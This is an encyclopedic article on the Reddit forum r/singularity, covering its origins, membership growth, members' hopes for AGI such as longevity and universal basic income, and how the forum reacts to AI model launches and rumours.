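# r/singularity: The Reddit Forum on AGI, Its Hopes, Its Disputes and Its Splinter

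## What is r/singularity, and how did it grow to four million members?

r/singularity is a forum on the discussion site Reddit for talk about the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or deep to foresee. It opened in January 2008, stayed small for over a decade, and gained most of its roughly four million members in 2023 and 2024. Members post news, rumours and arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work a person can.

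Reddit calls its topic forums subreddits. Anyone with an account can submit a link, picture or text, and other users comment on it and vote it up or down. Posts that quickly collect upvotes climb the page, where more people see them. Volunteer moderators write the rules and remove what breaks them. Joining a subreddit, also called subscribing, takes one click and only adds the forum's posts to the user's feed. People who never join can usually still read, vote and comment.

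### The idea behind the name

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam made the earliest known use of the word in this sense in May 1958, in a published recollection of his late colleague John von Neumann. In the passage, reproduced in Know Your Meme's *The Singularity*, Ulam recalled them discussing how technology was speeding up and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark was about the pace of change in general and did not mention thinking machines.

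The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the machines in 1965. Suppose someone builds a machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine can design a better one, which can design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. (The argument needs a further assumption, that each improvement doesn't get so much harder than the last that the chain stalls.)

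The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge combined the two ideas in a 1993 essay that spread the term online. He thought a greater-than-human mind might come from AI, biological enhancement or linking brains to computers, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Forecasting breaks down at that point because forecasters would have to predict the choices of a mind smarter than their own.

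Then Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, put dates on the idea. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) relies on trends in computing, above all Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, the number grows about a thousandfold in twenty years and a millionfold in forty. If computing power keeps growing this way, it passes the estimated power of a mouse brain, then a human brain, then all human brains together. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, with greatly extended lives for those who live to see it. The dates hold only if the doubling continues and raw computing power turns into intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker challenged the second condition in 2008, objecting that processing power is not "pixie dust".

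### A small forum beside a large one

In its first years Reddit had a main forum and a handful of others, on subjects such as science and politics. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Reddit* dates the decision to let users create their own forums to January 2008, and *Tracing Community Genealogy* (2018), a study of how new subreddits grow out of old ones, confirms the year. Know Your Meme dates r/singularity to 29 January 2008, which makes it one of the earliest user-created forums on Reddit. Within the year, Kurzweil had co-founded Singularity University and the blog Singularity Hub had started. The humour site Something Awful had already mocked the idea in "The Lie of the Technological Singularity", published a month before the forum opened.

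The sidebar, where moderators describe the forum, states beliefs as well as a topic. In a copy from about late April 2024, the moderators commit the forum to "intelligent understanding" of the moment when AI passes human intelligence. They write that the community predicts superintelligence "in the near future" and holds that "deliberate action ought to be taken" so that the singularity benefits humanity. This is close to a definition of singularitarianism, the belief that the singularity is likely and that people can make it go well. It is also more careful than the forum's reputation might suggest, since it treats the good outcome as something people have to work for. The posting rules are ordinary: stay on topic, discuss, don't advertise, be respectful. It is unclear how much of the wording dates back to 2008.

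r/singularity grew slowly for years. It gained between 5,000 and 8,000 members a year from 2013 to 2018, according to *About r/singularity*, its entry in The Hive Index, a directory of online communities.

r/Futurology, a forum for speculation about the future of humanity and technology, attracted the same sort of reader as r/singularity and was much bigger. It had reached 163,000 members in about two years when its moderators announced in April 2014 that it would become a "default" forum. Reddit automatically subscribed every new user to the defaults, as Alfonso explains in *Meet Reddit’s newest ‘front page’ community, r/futurology*. A place had opened because r/technology lost its default status after users discovered that its moderators were filtering out headlines containing any of some fifty terms, including "net neutrality" and "NSA". r/singularity gained only about 129,000 members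 from 2013 to 2021, so r/Futurology was well ahead even before it became a default. *Public perceptions of AI in healthcare* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists 21.6 million members for r/Futurology and 3.7 million for r/singularity.

### Two years that brought in most of the members

The Hive Index's yearly figures look like two different forums.

| Year | Members gained by r/singularity |
|---|---|
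| 2013–2018 | 5,000 to 8,000 a year |
| 2019 | 17,000 |
| 2020 | 33,000 |
| 2021 | 42,000 |
| 2022 | no figure |
| 2023 | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 1.8 million |
| 2025 | 342,000 |
| 2026, to November | 223,000 |

The listed gains total about 4.09 million, of which 3.4 million, or five sixths, came in 2023 and 2024. The list has no entries for 2022 or for the years before 2013. It is also unclear where the 2026 figures come from. The Hive Index credits its figures to GummySearch, a Reddit research tool, but Create and Grow, a marketing blog, reports that GummySearch closed on 30 November 2025.

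The Hive Index's figures can be checked against the April 2024 copy of the forum's page, which shows 2,264,966 subscribers. The index's gains to the end of 2023 total 1.73 million, which leaves about 540,000 for the first four months of 2024. That is 30 per cent of the year's gain in slightly under a third of the year, so the two sources are consistent and suggest that people were joining at a fairly steady rate.

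The second check is tighter. Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, a page from a service that monitors Reddit, shows 3,809,357 members in a copy stored on 9 January 2026. The listed gains to the end of 2025 add up to 3.87 million, some 60,000 more than that, even with nothing added for the missing years. Rounding can explain the difference, because the Hive Index gives 2023 and 2024 only to the nearest hundred thousand, but it leaves little room for a large separate gain in 2022. The entry for 2023 probably includes that year's gain. The Hive Index's *About r/ArtificialInteligence*, which covers another AI forum (the misspelling is the forum's own), also skips 2022, which suggests that the gap is in the data.

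So the overall shape is solid and the detail around 2022 is not. That is awkward, because ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022.

### What drove the rise

The most obvious explanation for the growth is ChatGPT. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, note that a subreddit for the chatbot appeared one day after its launch, and Sherwood News' *Subpar* put that forum at 2.8 million members in 2023. People who had never thought about machine intelligence started using ChatGPT, and some of them presumably looked for a place to discuss where the technology was heading. Other AI forums also grew faster. r/ArtificialInteligence gained 24,000 members in 2021 and 289,000 in 2023. Some people may have come to r/singularity through r/ChatGPT. A student data project, *Exploratory Data Analysis*, looked at the most active one per cent of contributors across a set of mostly technical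 subreddits between June 2023 and July 2024, and found that r/ChatGPT and r/singularity were among the pairs that shared the most of these contributors.

ChatGPT explains the start of r/singularity's rise better than the rest of it. Sherwood News found that r/ChatGPT's growth was already slowing in 2023, while r/singularity gained more members in 2024 than the year before. In 2025 r/singularity's gain fell by four fifths, although Dai and colleagues remark that ChatGPT's own growth had yet to slow. It is also hard to see why curiosity about a chatbot would have brought five times as many people in 2023 to a forum about the singularity as to one about artificial intelligence in general.

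The other possible explanation is Reddit itself. The site suggests forums to people when they sign up and shows them posts from forums they haven't joined. r/Futurology's history as a default shows how much a membership count can move when Reddit steers newcomers to a forum. Sherwood News reports that Reddit added 31.2 million daily users in the year to about autumn 2024, a rise of 47 per cent. One new member for every seventeen of those users would cover r/singularity's whole gain for 2024. A steady flow from recommendations would also fit the even pace of early 2024, and a change in what Reddit recommends would fit the sudden drop. The drop was also partly specific to r/singularity. Over the past year r/ArtificialInteligence, with half the members, gained about 368,000 against r/singularity's 240,000.

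Search engines may have contributed to the subreddit's growth. Inbound Blogging, a marketing blog and not a strong source, reports that changes at Google raised search traffic to Reddit by 374 per cent from October 2023. That was too late to affect growth for most of 2023 but could have helped in 2024.

This evidence is all circumstantial. Site-wide growth of 47 per cent can't fully explain why r/singularity doubled in 2024. For recommendations to explain it, Reddit must have favoured this forum in particular, and no public data show that it did. The drop in 2025 could also have happened because AI came to seem ordinary. Dai and colleagues found that posts on r/ChatGPT came to treat the chatbot as an everyday product, and people who see AI that way have less reason to seek out a forum about it radically changing the world. Most likely, ChatGPT created the interest and Reddit's recommendations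 amplified it, but only Reddit's records of how each member arrived could show how much each contributed.

### How many of the four million take part

The four million figure includes people who subscribed but no longer visit. ARRG, a University of Alabama team that studies Reddit, points out that users have little reason to cancel a subscription to a quiet forum, because it takes up no space in their feeds. The team plotted subscribers against comments for the twenty most popular subreddits from 2012 to 2020. Subscribers and comments rose together on r/worldnews. Comments levelled off on r/todayilearned while subscribers kept climbing, and comments eventually fell on r/videos.

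Reddit reached the same conclusion. In September 2025 it replaced the member count on each forum's page with two weekly figures, one for visitors and one for posts and comments. In a statement quoted by Tubefilter (2025), the company said subscriber numbers were "often a measure of a subreddit's age and not current activity". For r/singularity, the old count instead measures how many people joined in one two-year wave.

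A forum can have far more members than weekly visitors. Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* ranks the twenty most visited general-audience forums in November 2025, and the last of them drew 4.7 million visitors in the week. Neither r/worldnews, which has 45.6 million members by Tang and colleagues' count, nor r/Futurology is on the list. Even if all of r/Futurology's visitors were members, at least three quarters of its members did not visit that week.

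The best figures for posts and comments at r/singularity itself come from *Exploratory Data Analysis*. From June 2023 to July 2024 the forum received 37,112 posts and 1,166,552 comments, or roughly 87 posts and 2,700 comments a day. That is one comment a day for every 830 members, based on the April 2024 membership. A few threads get nearly all the comments. Across r/singularity, r/Futurology and r/neoliberal, which the project grouped together, the median post drew one comment while the average was 59. Even popular subjects reach only a small share of the membership. The Lurk Report's *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem* counted 26 posts on robotics, the most prominent topic, in one month of spring 2026, with about 48,000 upvotes in total.

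Still, r/singularity is active for its size. Over the same fourteen months, r/Futurology had fewer posts (15,884) and fewer comments (898,463), despite its millions of members. A forum that people chose to join seems to produce more conversation per member than one to which Reddit once subscribed them automatically, though r/Futurology's moderators may also let less through.

That conversation probably needs a few thousand regulars. *Multi-layer network analysis of deliberation in an online discussion platform* (2024) examined 72 subreddits over eight weeks and counted the users who wrote at least sixteen comments in that time. The median forum had 3,798 such users, and the middle half of forums had between 2,479 and 4,483, regardless of how many subscribers they had. If r/singularity is anything like those forums, about one member in a thousand writes most of the comments.

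## What do members hope AGI will bring?

Members of r/singularity often hope that AGI will bring virtual worlds that feel real, far longer lives, goods so cheap that nobody goes without, and an income that doesn't depend on a job. All four hopes start from the idea that AGI could do research. Because software can be copied, one AGI would soon amount to millions of researchers working around the clock. If they also set off the intelligence explosion that Good described, they would produce artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human, and problems that might have taken centuries to solve would take years.

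What has to happen after that step varies a lot, and some of it has little to do with AI.

### Worlds fed to the brain

Full-dive VR is a hypothetical form of virtual reality that would feed directly into the brain and engage all the senses. A forum post reproduced in PulseAugur's *AI Acceleration Fuels Speculation on Immersive Virtual Reality Timelines* describes it as "some sort of BCI system you plug into your brain". A BCI, or brain-computer interface, reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it.

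The Japanese novel series *Sword Art Online* popularised the phrase "full dive", and much of the futurist version of the idea comes from Kurzweil. Vikoulov's *Nearing the Simulation Singularity* describes the usual route, in which nanobots the size of blood cells create artificial realities from inside the nervous system at some point in the 2030s. The abbreviation "FDVR" is used mostly on the forum. The blog post *Thoughts on FDVR* reports that searches for the term kept leading back to r/singularity, and that its author had never heard of a researcher working towards the technology.

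The interface would have to intercept the brain's commands to the muscles, so that a user who decides to run does so in the game while lying still in bed. It would also have to send the brain signals for sight, sound, touch and balance that feel real. Members hope AGI will work out how the brain encodes these commands and sensations, design the hardware and then generate the worlds. In an archived thread about life after AI has automated all the jobs, one member hoped for games whose plots change with the player's excitement and stress.

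Generating virtual worlds is easier than delivering them to the brain. Implants already let some paralysed people move a cursor by thought, and cochlear implants send a coarse version of sound to the auditory nerve, but these are far from supplying every sense at once to a healthy person.

Some members doubt that full-dive VR will arrive soon. One argued in a January 2024 post that it could easily be 50 to 100 years away, because most countries would consider it unethical to test brain implants on people with no medical need for them. The post recommended a good headset, force-feedback gloves and a treadmill that works in every direction. This is a strong objection to the AGI route in particular, because a smarter designer may need fewer attempts, but somebody still has to implant the device in a person and watch its effects for years. The website Future Timeline had forecast full immersion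 for 2039, largely on Kurzweil's authority, but its editor later called that highly unlikely.

Not everyone on the forum looks forward to it. Another archived post described a future in which most people plug into perfect worlds and abandon their "boring realities", a prospect its author found scary.

### Living until medicine catches up

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per year. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey did much to spread the idea in the 2000s. Reaching it requires treatments to improve faster than people age, but doesn't require a cure for ageing.

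A person with 30 years left to live uses up one each year. If medicine adds 0.2 years of life expectancy a year, the net loss is 0.8, and the person lives another 37.5 years (30 ÷ 0.8). If medicine adds 1.1, the person gains 0.1 a year and has 31 years left after a decade.

| Years medicine adds each year | Change in years left | How long 30 years last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 30 years |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 37.5 years |
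| 0.5 | −0.5 | 60 years |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 300 years |
| 1.1 | +0.1 | never run out |

Nearly all the benefit comes close to the threshold. Raising the rate from zero to 0.5 adds 30 years of life, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds another 240. These figures hold only if the rate is permanent and applies at the person's own age. A rise in life expectancy at birth may come from saving infants, which does nothing for a sixty-year-old. "Never" is also an average, since people would still die in accidents.

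This arithmetic is also why dates matter so much to believers. If life expectancy rises by 0.2 years each year, someone with 10 years left will live another 12.5. A breakthrough in 15 years would come too late for that person but in time for someone with 30 years left, which is why some members measure any delay to AI in lives lost.

Kurzweil told an audience in 2024 that by 2029 "diligent" people would get back a full year for every year they lived, and more than a year after that, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025). Asked whether anyone in the room would live to 500, he said "Absolutely". In 2009 he made the forecast that most resembles this one, that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, and it failed. He does better with computers, having predicted in 1990 that a machine would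 beat a human at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997, but a good record on chess is weak evidence about medicine. He put his own accuracy at 86 per cent in 2010, though Becker notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

Believers would answer that no AGI existed to help the earlier forecast come true. They expect AI to work out what causes ageing, design treatments and keep improving them. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AI learned language and art from billions of examples, that no comparable store of data exists on the biochemistry of human ageing, and that reading scientific papers can't make up for the missing data.

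AI could direct experiments to collect the missing data, so the objection doesn't rule out progress, but laboratory and clinical work would still cause delay. Showing that a drug lengthens human life takes decades unless researchers can agree on an early sign that reliably predicts longer life. No trial has yet shown that a treatment slows ageing in people. Members in the thread about life after jobs mostly didn't discuss this testing. One planned to play basketball once ageing was reversible, and another wondered what indefinite lifespans would do to marriages.

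### Goods without workers

Post-scarcity is an imagined economy in which automation makes most goods nearly free. It is part of Kurzweil's singularity, in which, by Becker's summary, poverty and want disappear because machines satisfy every desire at once. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2025 essay that with abundant intelligence and energy, and "good governance", people could in theory have anything else. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* discusses the essay.

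The reasoning is that the price of a chair includes wages at every stage of production. People make the chair, and other people cut the wood, run the power station and drive the lorry. If machines did all of this work, and also built the machines, wages would no longer be part of the price.

Even without wages, however, prices would still include the cost of land, minerals and energy, plus whatever profit the owners of the machines can charge. Chairs could become very cheap, but houses by the sea could not, because seafront is limited.

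The plan also needs machines that can do physical work, and members are harder to impress with robots than the forum's reputation suggests. By 2026 AI was solving open problems in mathematics, and a robot had beaten the human time for a half-marathon. Yet in a spring 2026 thread that The Lurk Report covered, a member dismissed a robot's acrobatics and asked to see it do the laundry.

Members often want to do ordinary things with abundance. In the archived thread, the answers included gaming, hiking, drawing, raising children and seeing New Zealand. One member wanted a personal spaceship. Another expected to be poor "unless I manage to hold some equity". That comment got three votes, compared with 24 for the gaming comment, but it raises a problem the others don't mention, which is that cheap goods don't help people who have no income at all.

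### From a monthly payment to a share of the machines

The usual answer is universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The idea is much older than AGI. *Whatever happened to U.B.I.?*, an essay on its recent history, describes how it won over both wealthy technology libertarians and policy-minded left-liberals in the 2010s. In 2016 Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced a study of UBI in anticipation of technology replacing jobs. In this plan, AGI would replace the jobs and create the wealth that pays for UBI. The plan would need no further invention, but it would need a government willing to collect the taxes and make the payments.

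On 30 April 2026 Altman said in an interview that he no longer believed in UBI as strongly as before. Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* notes that he didn't reject it entirely. He now preferred collective ownership, perhaps of company shares or of compute, the processing power that runs AI. TechSpot had earlier reported his proposal for a "universal basic compute". The r/singularity post about the interview, copied in AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*, drew about 1,700 points and 418 comments. The poster asked how people without jobs would pay a mortgage in AI tokens, and called the idea a modern "Let them eat cake".

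The post also quoted the results of the trial that Altman helped to fund, which gave low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients spent more, but the researchers found no direct evidence of better health or access to healthcare. These results are of little use in predicting the effects of UBI after AGI, because the trial supplemented some people's incomes in an economy full of jobs rather than replacing everyone's wages.

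The Lurk Report quotes a commenter who objected that UBI "would be insufficient if 20 people owned everything". The commenter wanted broad collective ownership of the world's enterprises to prevent a catastrophic concentration of power.

Suppose twenty people own machines that produce $100 trillion of goods a year, and the government taxes them to pay everyone else a fixed $20 trillion. If output doubles and the payment stays the same, the public's share falls from a fifth to a tenth. If the public had instead owned a fifth of the machines, its income would have doubled too. Lawmakers could raise the payment, but the people asking them to would have lost their main source of leverage, the ability to strike.

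So the dispute is partly about money and partly about power, and ownership matters more to the question of power. A commenter on *UBI isn't designed for technological unemployment*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that people earn money by selling the use of land, labour or capital. Once labour is worth little, taxing it can't fund payments, but automation makes society richer, and that wealth can still be taxed. On this view, a well-funded UBI is affordable. It is less clear whether twenty owners would let a government keep collecting the tax.

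The complaint about mortgages overlooks that people could sell their compute for money under Altman's proposal. He and the commenter agree that cash isn't enough, but they differ over what people would own. A ration of compute is worth its market price and carries no vote on how an AI company behaves, whereas collective ownership of the companies could include one. The Lurk Report interprets the thread as a sign that the forum's economic worries are shifting from income to ownership. That is one newsletter's interpretation of one month, although the member who hoped to hold some equity had the same worry earlier.

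### "Rapture for nerds"

Critics have long called the singularity the "rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven at the end of the world. The two are alike in that believers expect a greater intelligence to arrive and end want and death within their lifetime. Kurzweil even expects the dead to return. Becker describes Kurzweil's plan to have AI recreate his father from fifty boxes of belongings, DNA from the grave and other people's memories. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) calls this kind of thinking a techno-utopian dream in which technology rescues people from a body "bound-to-death".

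In the MIT Technology Review essay *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) instead compares belief in AGI to conspiracy thinking. He says the belief is rooted in the myth of a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything, which he calls "a dream, unmoored from reality".

The reply is that a forecast should be judged on evidence, whatever its emotional appeal. People wanted to fly for thousands of years, and that desire was no argument against aeroplanes. This reply seems correct but incomplete. Heaven's verdict also looks weaker when applied to AGI itself than to the paradise people attach to it, since the range of things AI can do has kept growing since he wrote.

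But the reply commits believers to dropping forecasts that fail, and some of the four hopes are easier to test than others. Anyone can check Kurzweil's claim about 2029 within a few years. The comparison with religion has more force for post-scarcity, because there is no agreed threshold for it and so nobody can ever show that it is late.

It can also oversimplify religion. In *Blessed by the algorithm*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2020) studied 181 tweets describing their writers or others as "blessed by the algorithm". She warns against treating religion as a product of need alone, which leaves out desire, culture and the way ideas spread online. She also argues that jokes can feed belief, and members of the forum joke often. When the member who started the thread about life after jobs suggested practising one's prayers, another replied by pledging service to the machine god of the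 game Warhammer 40,000.

No published survey appears to have asked members why they want AGI, so it is unknown whether unhappiness with work or health draws them to these hopes. In the closest text analysis, *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023), Qi, Pan and colleagues collected 33,912 Reddit comments about AI from the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Of these, 6,797 came from r/singularity, more than from any other forum. They used ChatGPT to label each comment's tone and found more positive than negative comments on r/singularity, and the reverse on r/Futurology. The labels agreed only moderately well with human judgement, and a cheerful remark about a chatbot counts as positive regardless of its author's views on immortality.

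*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) comes closer to personal motives, describing lonely and distressed people who turn to chatbots for company. But it pools r/singularity with ten other forums, several of them devoted to AI companions, and studies why people talk to AI now rather than what they want from it later.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal and varied. In the archived thread, one member needed "a lot of health issues cured" before anything else. Two others remembered the pandemic fondly for the time it gave them at home. A fourth, who worked remotely while travelling the world, planned to carry on much as before.

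## How does the forum react to new models and rumours, and how often is it right?

Members of r/singularity usually post more about AI companies and their upcoming models than about immortality. Nobody seems to have measured how often the forum is right about these companies and models. In the cases below, journalists had already reported most of the rumours that proved true. Forecasts that gave dates have tended to be too early, but in mathematics the doubters have recently been less accurate than the enthusiasts.

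### From hint to verdict

A release usually begins with a hint. An employee of an AI company or an anonymous account with supposed inside knowledge posts something cryptic on X, and members try to work out what it means. The hint can be very slight. At the end of 2025, a member saw ChatGPT's text come out jumbled and then rearrange itself, and asked whether this was just lag or OpenAI was testing a model that drafts a whole passage and refines it instead of writing word by word.

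On launch day the company publishes charts of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare models, but the company chooses which benchmarks to show. Members then try the model themselves, often on puzzles that earlier models failed. In 2024 a popular one was to count the r's in "strawberry". Models often answered two instead of three, because they receive text as numerical codes for chunks of words and not as letters. Anyone can repeat a test like this in seconds, but it is a poor guide to how a model would handle a day's work.

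The forum's verdict on a new model may not last. Around New Year 2026 a member described a pattern in which a new model does so well that people make it their main tool, but within weeks or months it seems lazier and more forgetful. The member named Google's Gemini 3 Pro and wondered whether companies quietly downgrade their models to save money or users simply get used to them. Luck could also explain the pattern. People adopt a model because its first answers impressed them, and if some of those answers were lucky, later ones will be worse on average even if the model hasn't changed. The member suggested running the same benchmark in the first week and again in the fifth or sixth. This is a good test, because a clear drop on a large benchmark would be hard to put down to luck or to users getting used to the model.

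Voting favours claims that people can judge at a glance. Reddit used to publish its ranking code, and in that version a post's rank rose with the logarithm of its votes, so the first ten upvotes counted for as much as the next ninety. A post needed ten times a rival's votes to make up for being twelve and a half hours older. Reddit has changed its ranking since, but early votes still matter. Readers can upvote a screenshot that announces AGI in two seconds, but checking the claim can take hours, and by then the post has risen or sunk.

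Commenters are often more sceptical than the forum's most upvoted titles suggest, and some accelerationist members resent that scepticism. One of the biggest threads that The Lurk Report covered in spring 2026 was about how Hollywood was "so screwed". In another, which praised "Pixar level" animation made with AI, a commenter pointed out that a bird seemed to be mouthing the wrong lines.

### "Achieved internally"

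On 18 September 2023 an anonymous leaker wrote on X that AGI had been "achieved internally" at OpenAI. People called it nonsense, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*. About a week later, members of r/singularity were discussing the deactivation of an account linked to the leak when Altman joined the thread and wrote the same sentence. It was his first Reddit comment in seven years, according to The Rundown AI's *Sam Altman teases AGI*.

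He soon edited the comment to say that he was "just memeing" and that nobody would announce AGI in a Reddit comment. DailyAI reports that many people on Reddit and X accused him of trolling. An OpenAI researcher continued the joke with an AI-generated picture of the company's offices overflowing with paperclips, a reference to philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity while following an instruction to make paperclips.

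No evidence has emerged that OpenAI had AGI in 2023. Altman had only repeated the leaker's words, so there was never a second source, although until the edit his comment looked like confirmation from the person best placed to know. The Algorithmic Bridge added that outsiders couldn't completely rule the claim out, partly because people don't agree on what AGI is.

The same rumour returned sixteen months later. Claims that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI went viral on X, as Nolan (2025) describes in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, and this time Altman denied them.

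### Strawberry

The strawberry rumour was more accurate. It began in November 2023, when Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*. Some people speculated that Q* was dangerous and had played a part in Altman's brief dismissal that month. By the summer of 2024, Reuters had reported that the project was now called Strawberry. In early August, Altman posted a photo of strawberries with a caption about his garden.

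An anonymous account then began posting about strawberries, and on 7 August it welcomed its readers to "level two". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI could be about to drop Project Strawberry in huge ChatGPT upgrade* explains that OpenAI describes five levels on the way to AGI, starting with chatbots, followed by "reasoners", which can solve harder problems. Altman replied to the account with "amazing tbh", and DailyAI's *Why is the AI world ranting on about strawberries?* (2024) describes the mass speculation that followed on X and Reddit.

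On 27 August the technology news site The Information reported that the model could launch that autumn. Its sources said the model could solve mathematics problems it had never seen and complete the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly preparing to launch new ‘Strawberry’ AI model* (2024) also mentions an earlier claim that the model scored over 90 per cent on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

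OpenAI released the model as o1 on 12 September. *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024) confirmed that its internal name had been "Strawberry". So the rumour was right about the name, the rough date and the main advance, reasoning. The 90 per cent claim held for the full model, which scored 94.8 per cent on MATH by OpenAI's launch figures, but not for the preview available that day, which scored 85.5 per cent.

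Other details were wrong or early. Reuters' sources had described a system that would browse the web by itself and carry out long research tasks, but OpenAI didn't release a product like that until February 2025. One theory was that the name alluded to the letter-counting puzzle, but Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher whom Willison quotes, said the team had picked a random word and the match was a coincidence.

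The anonymous account deserves little credit for this. Reuters had published the project's name before the strawberry posts began, and DailyAI describes the account as a kind of meme or satire account. A member who ignored the account and read the news would have known at least as much. But Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the account, and his reply made an anonymous claim look more credible, as his comment in 2023 had.

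### What people complain about after a launch

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, provide the best measurements of how Reddit users react to launches. They collected 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits found by searching for the names of AI companies and products, so their results describe people who discuss these products on Reddit, not r/singularity in particular. They used a language model to label posts as positive, neutral or negative, and compared the share of each before and after every release.

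| Release | Change in positive posts (percentage points) | Change in negative posts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +3.7 | +0.1 |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

DeepSeek's R1 was so popular that people couldn't get onto it. Posts about it rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 after, and many were about errors and downtime. Where people compared R1 with its rivals, they often admired it. Its poor result in the table therefore doesn't make it the great failure of the period, and the table shouldn't be read as a ranking of the models.

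In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made it the default in ChatGPT in place of GPT-4o, which some users treated as a companion. They complained about losing it. Others said that GPT-5 was worse, or that the change had disrupted how they wrote and coded. The anger eased with GPT-5.1, although Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute this more to fading complaints than to new enthusiasm.

GPT-4o had itself disappointed people in May 2024. OpenAI demonstrated a model that could hold a spoken conversation and see through a camera, but many of these features were missing or limited at launch. The share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest rise of any theme in the study. Claude 4 was the opposite case. Anthropic made its coding tool, Claude Code, publicly available at the same time, so people could use the model right away.

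Even when these complaints are accurate, they are weak evidence about progress in AI, because someone who can't log in or who misses an old model is reporting on a product. The labels are also imperfect, and posts over the whole period were more often negative (38 per cent) than positive (20 per cent).

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with impressive charts, but the model was poorly received. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI chose the charts somewhat selectively. The first compared Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at that model's most expensive setting. Astra still matched or beat Fable on several measures in independent tests, and it scored 41 per cent on a robotics benchmark where the previous best was 20.

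Yet Mowshowitz found that most of the feedback was negative. Astra could solve extremely hard problems and then misunderstand what its user wanted. Altman conceded that OpenAI had "more work ahead" on making its models pleasant to use. In this case the complaints were right, but so were the charts, which measured how well Astra solved problems rather than how well it understood its users.

### Mathematics, wrong in both directions

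Mathematics ought to settle arguments about progress, since a proof is either correct or not. It has still caught out both camps.

On 31 December 2025 a member posted a correction to claims that AI had solved several Erdős problems in the previous couple of weeks. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand of these problems. Some are very hard, and others have had little attention. A problem listed as open may already have been solved in a forgotten paper, so a model that finds the paper can seem to have solved the problem itself. The claim that "AI solved an Erdős problem" can therefore mean several things, some of them modest.

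By spring 2026, members were debating whether a result produced with a model's help should change their timelines, meaning their expected dates for AGI. In October, OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Hive Index lists a forum post titled "AI Closes in on the Riemann Hypothesis", which a sensible reader would have dismissed as hype a year earlier.

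The member who posted the correction was right about those weeks in December, but anyone who took it as a sign that AI was years away from serious mathematics was proved wrong within ten months. Enthusiasts made mistakes too. In 2024, one publicly predicted a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models, the line that began with o1, would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Each of these problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, carries a million-dollar prize. The forecast failed, but it missed the date by less than a year, much closer than a forecast of "not in my lifetime" would have been.

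### Arguing about the evidence

According to the Lurk Report, such experience has changed what members argue about. Accelerationists and sceptics used to fight over how fast AI was moving. In spring 2026 the report found members arguing about the evidence: whether a demonstration was typical, whether a benchmark meant anything, and whose expertise counted. In a thread about machine consciousness, one commenter mocked the others for thinking they knew better than a researcher with fourteen years at Google DeepMind.

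The 26 robotics posts that month drew 48,000 upvotes and more than 8,700 comments, or roughly 1,850 upvotes and 335 comments each. Members clearly liked watching robots, but in a thread about a company's production line, one commenter objected that building them is different from having them "reliably complete tasks in the real world". A thread about drones and ground robots capturing enemy positions drew a similarly measured comment that terminators were still far off but a new era of warfare had begun.

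The writer is pseudonymous and chose which comments to quote, but the account fits the cases above. The writer thinks members can be "right to feel acceleration and still wrong about many individual examples".

### Ten years of predictions

Around each New Year, a thread invites members to predict dates for AGI, ASI and the singularity. The tenth appeared at the end of 2025. According to its introduction, people had stopped asking whether generative AI was real progress and now asked what it could do in practice, such as plan, use tools and finish tasks. Another member started a thread that week to ask which predictions for 2026 would "age like milk".

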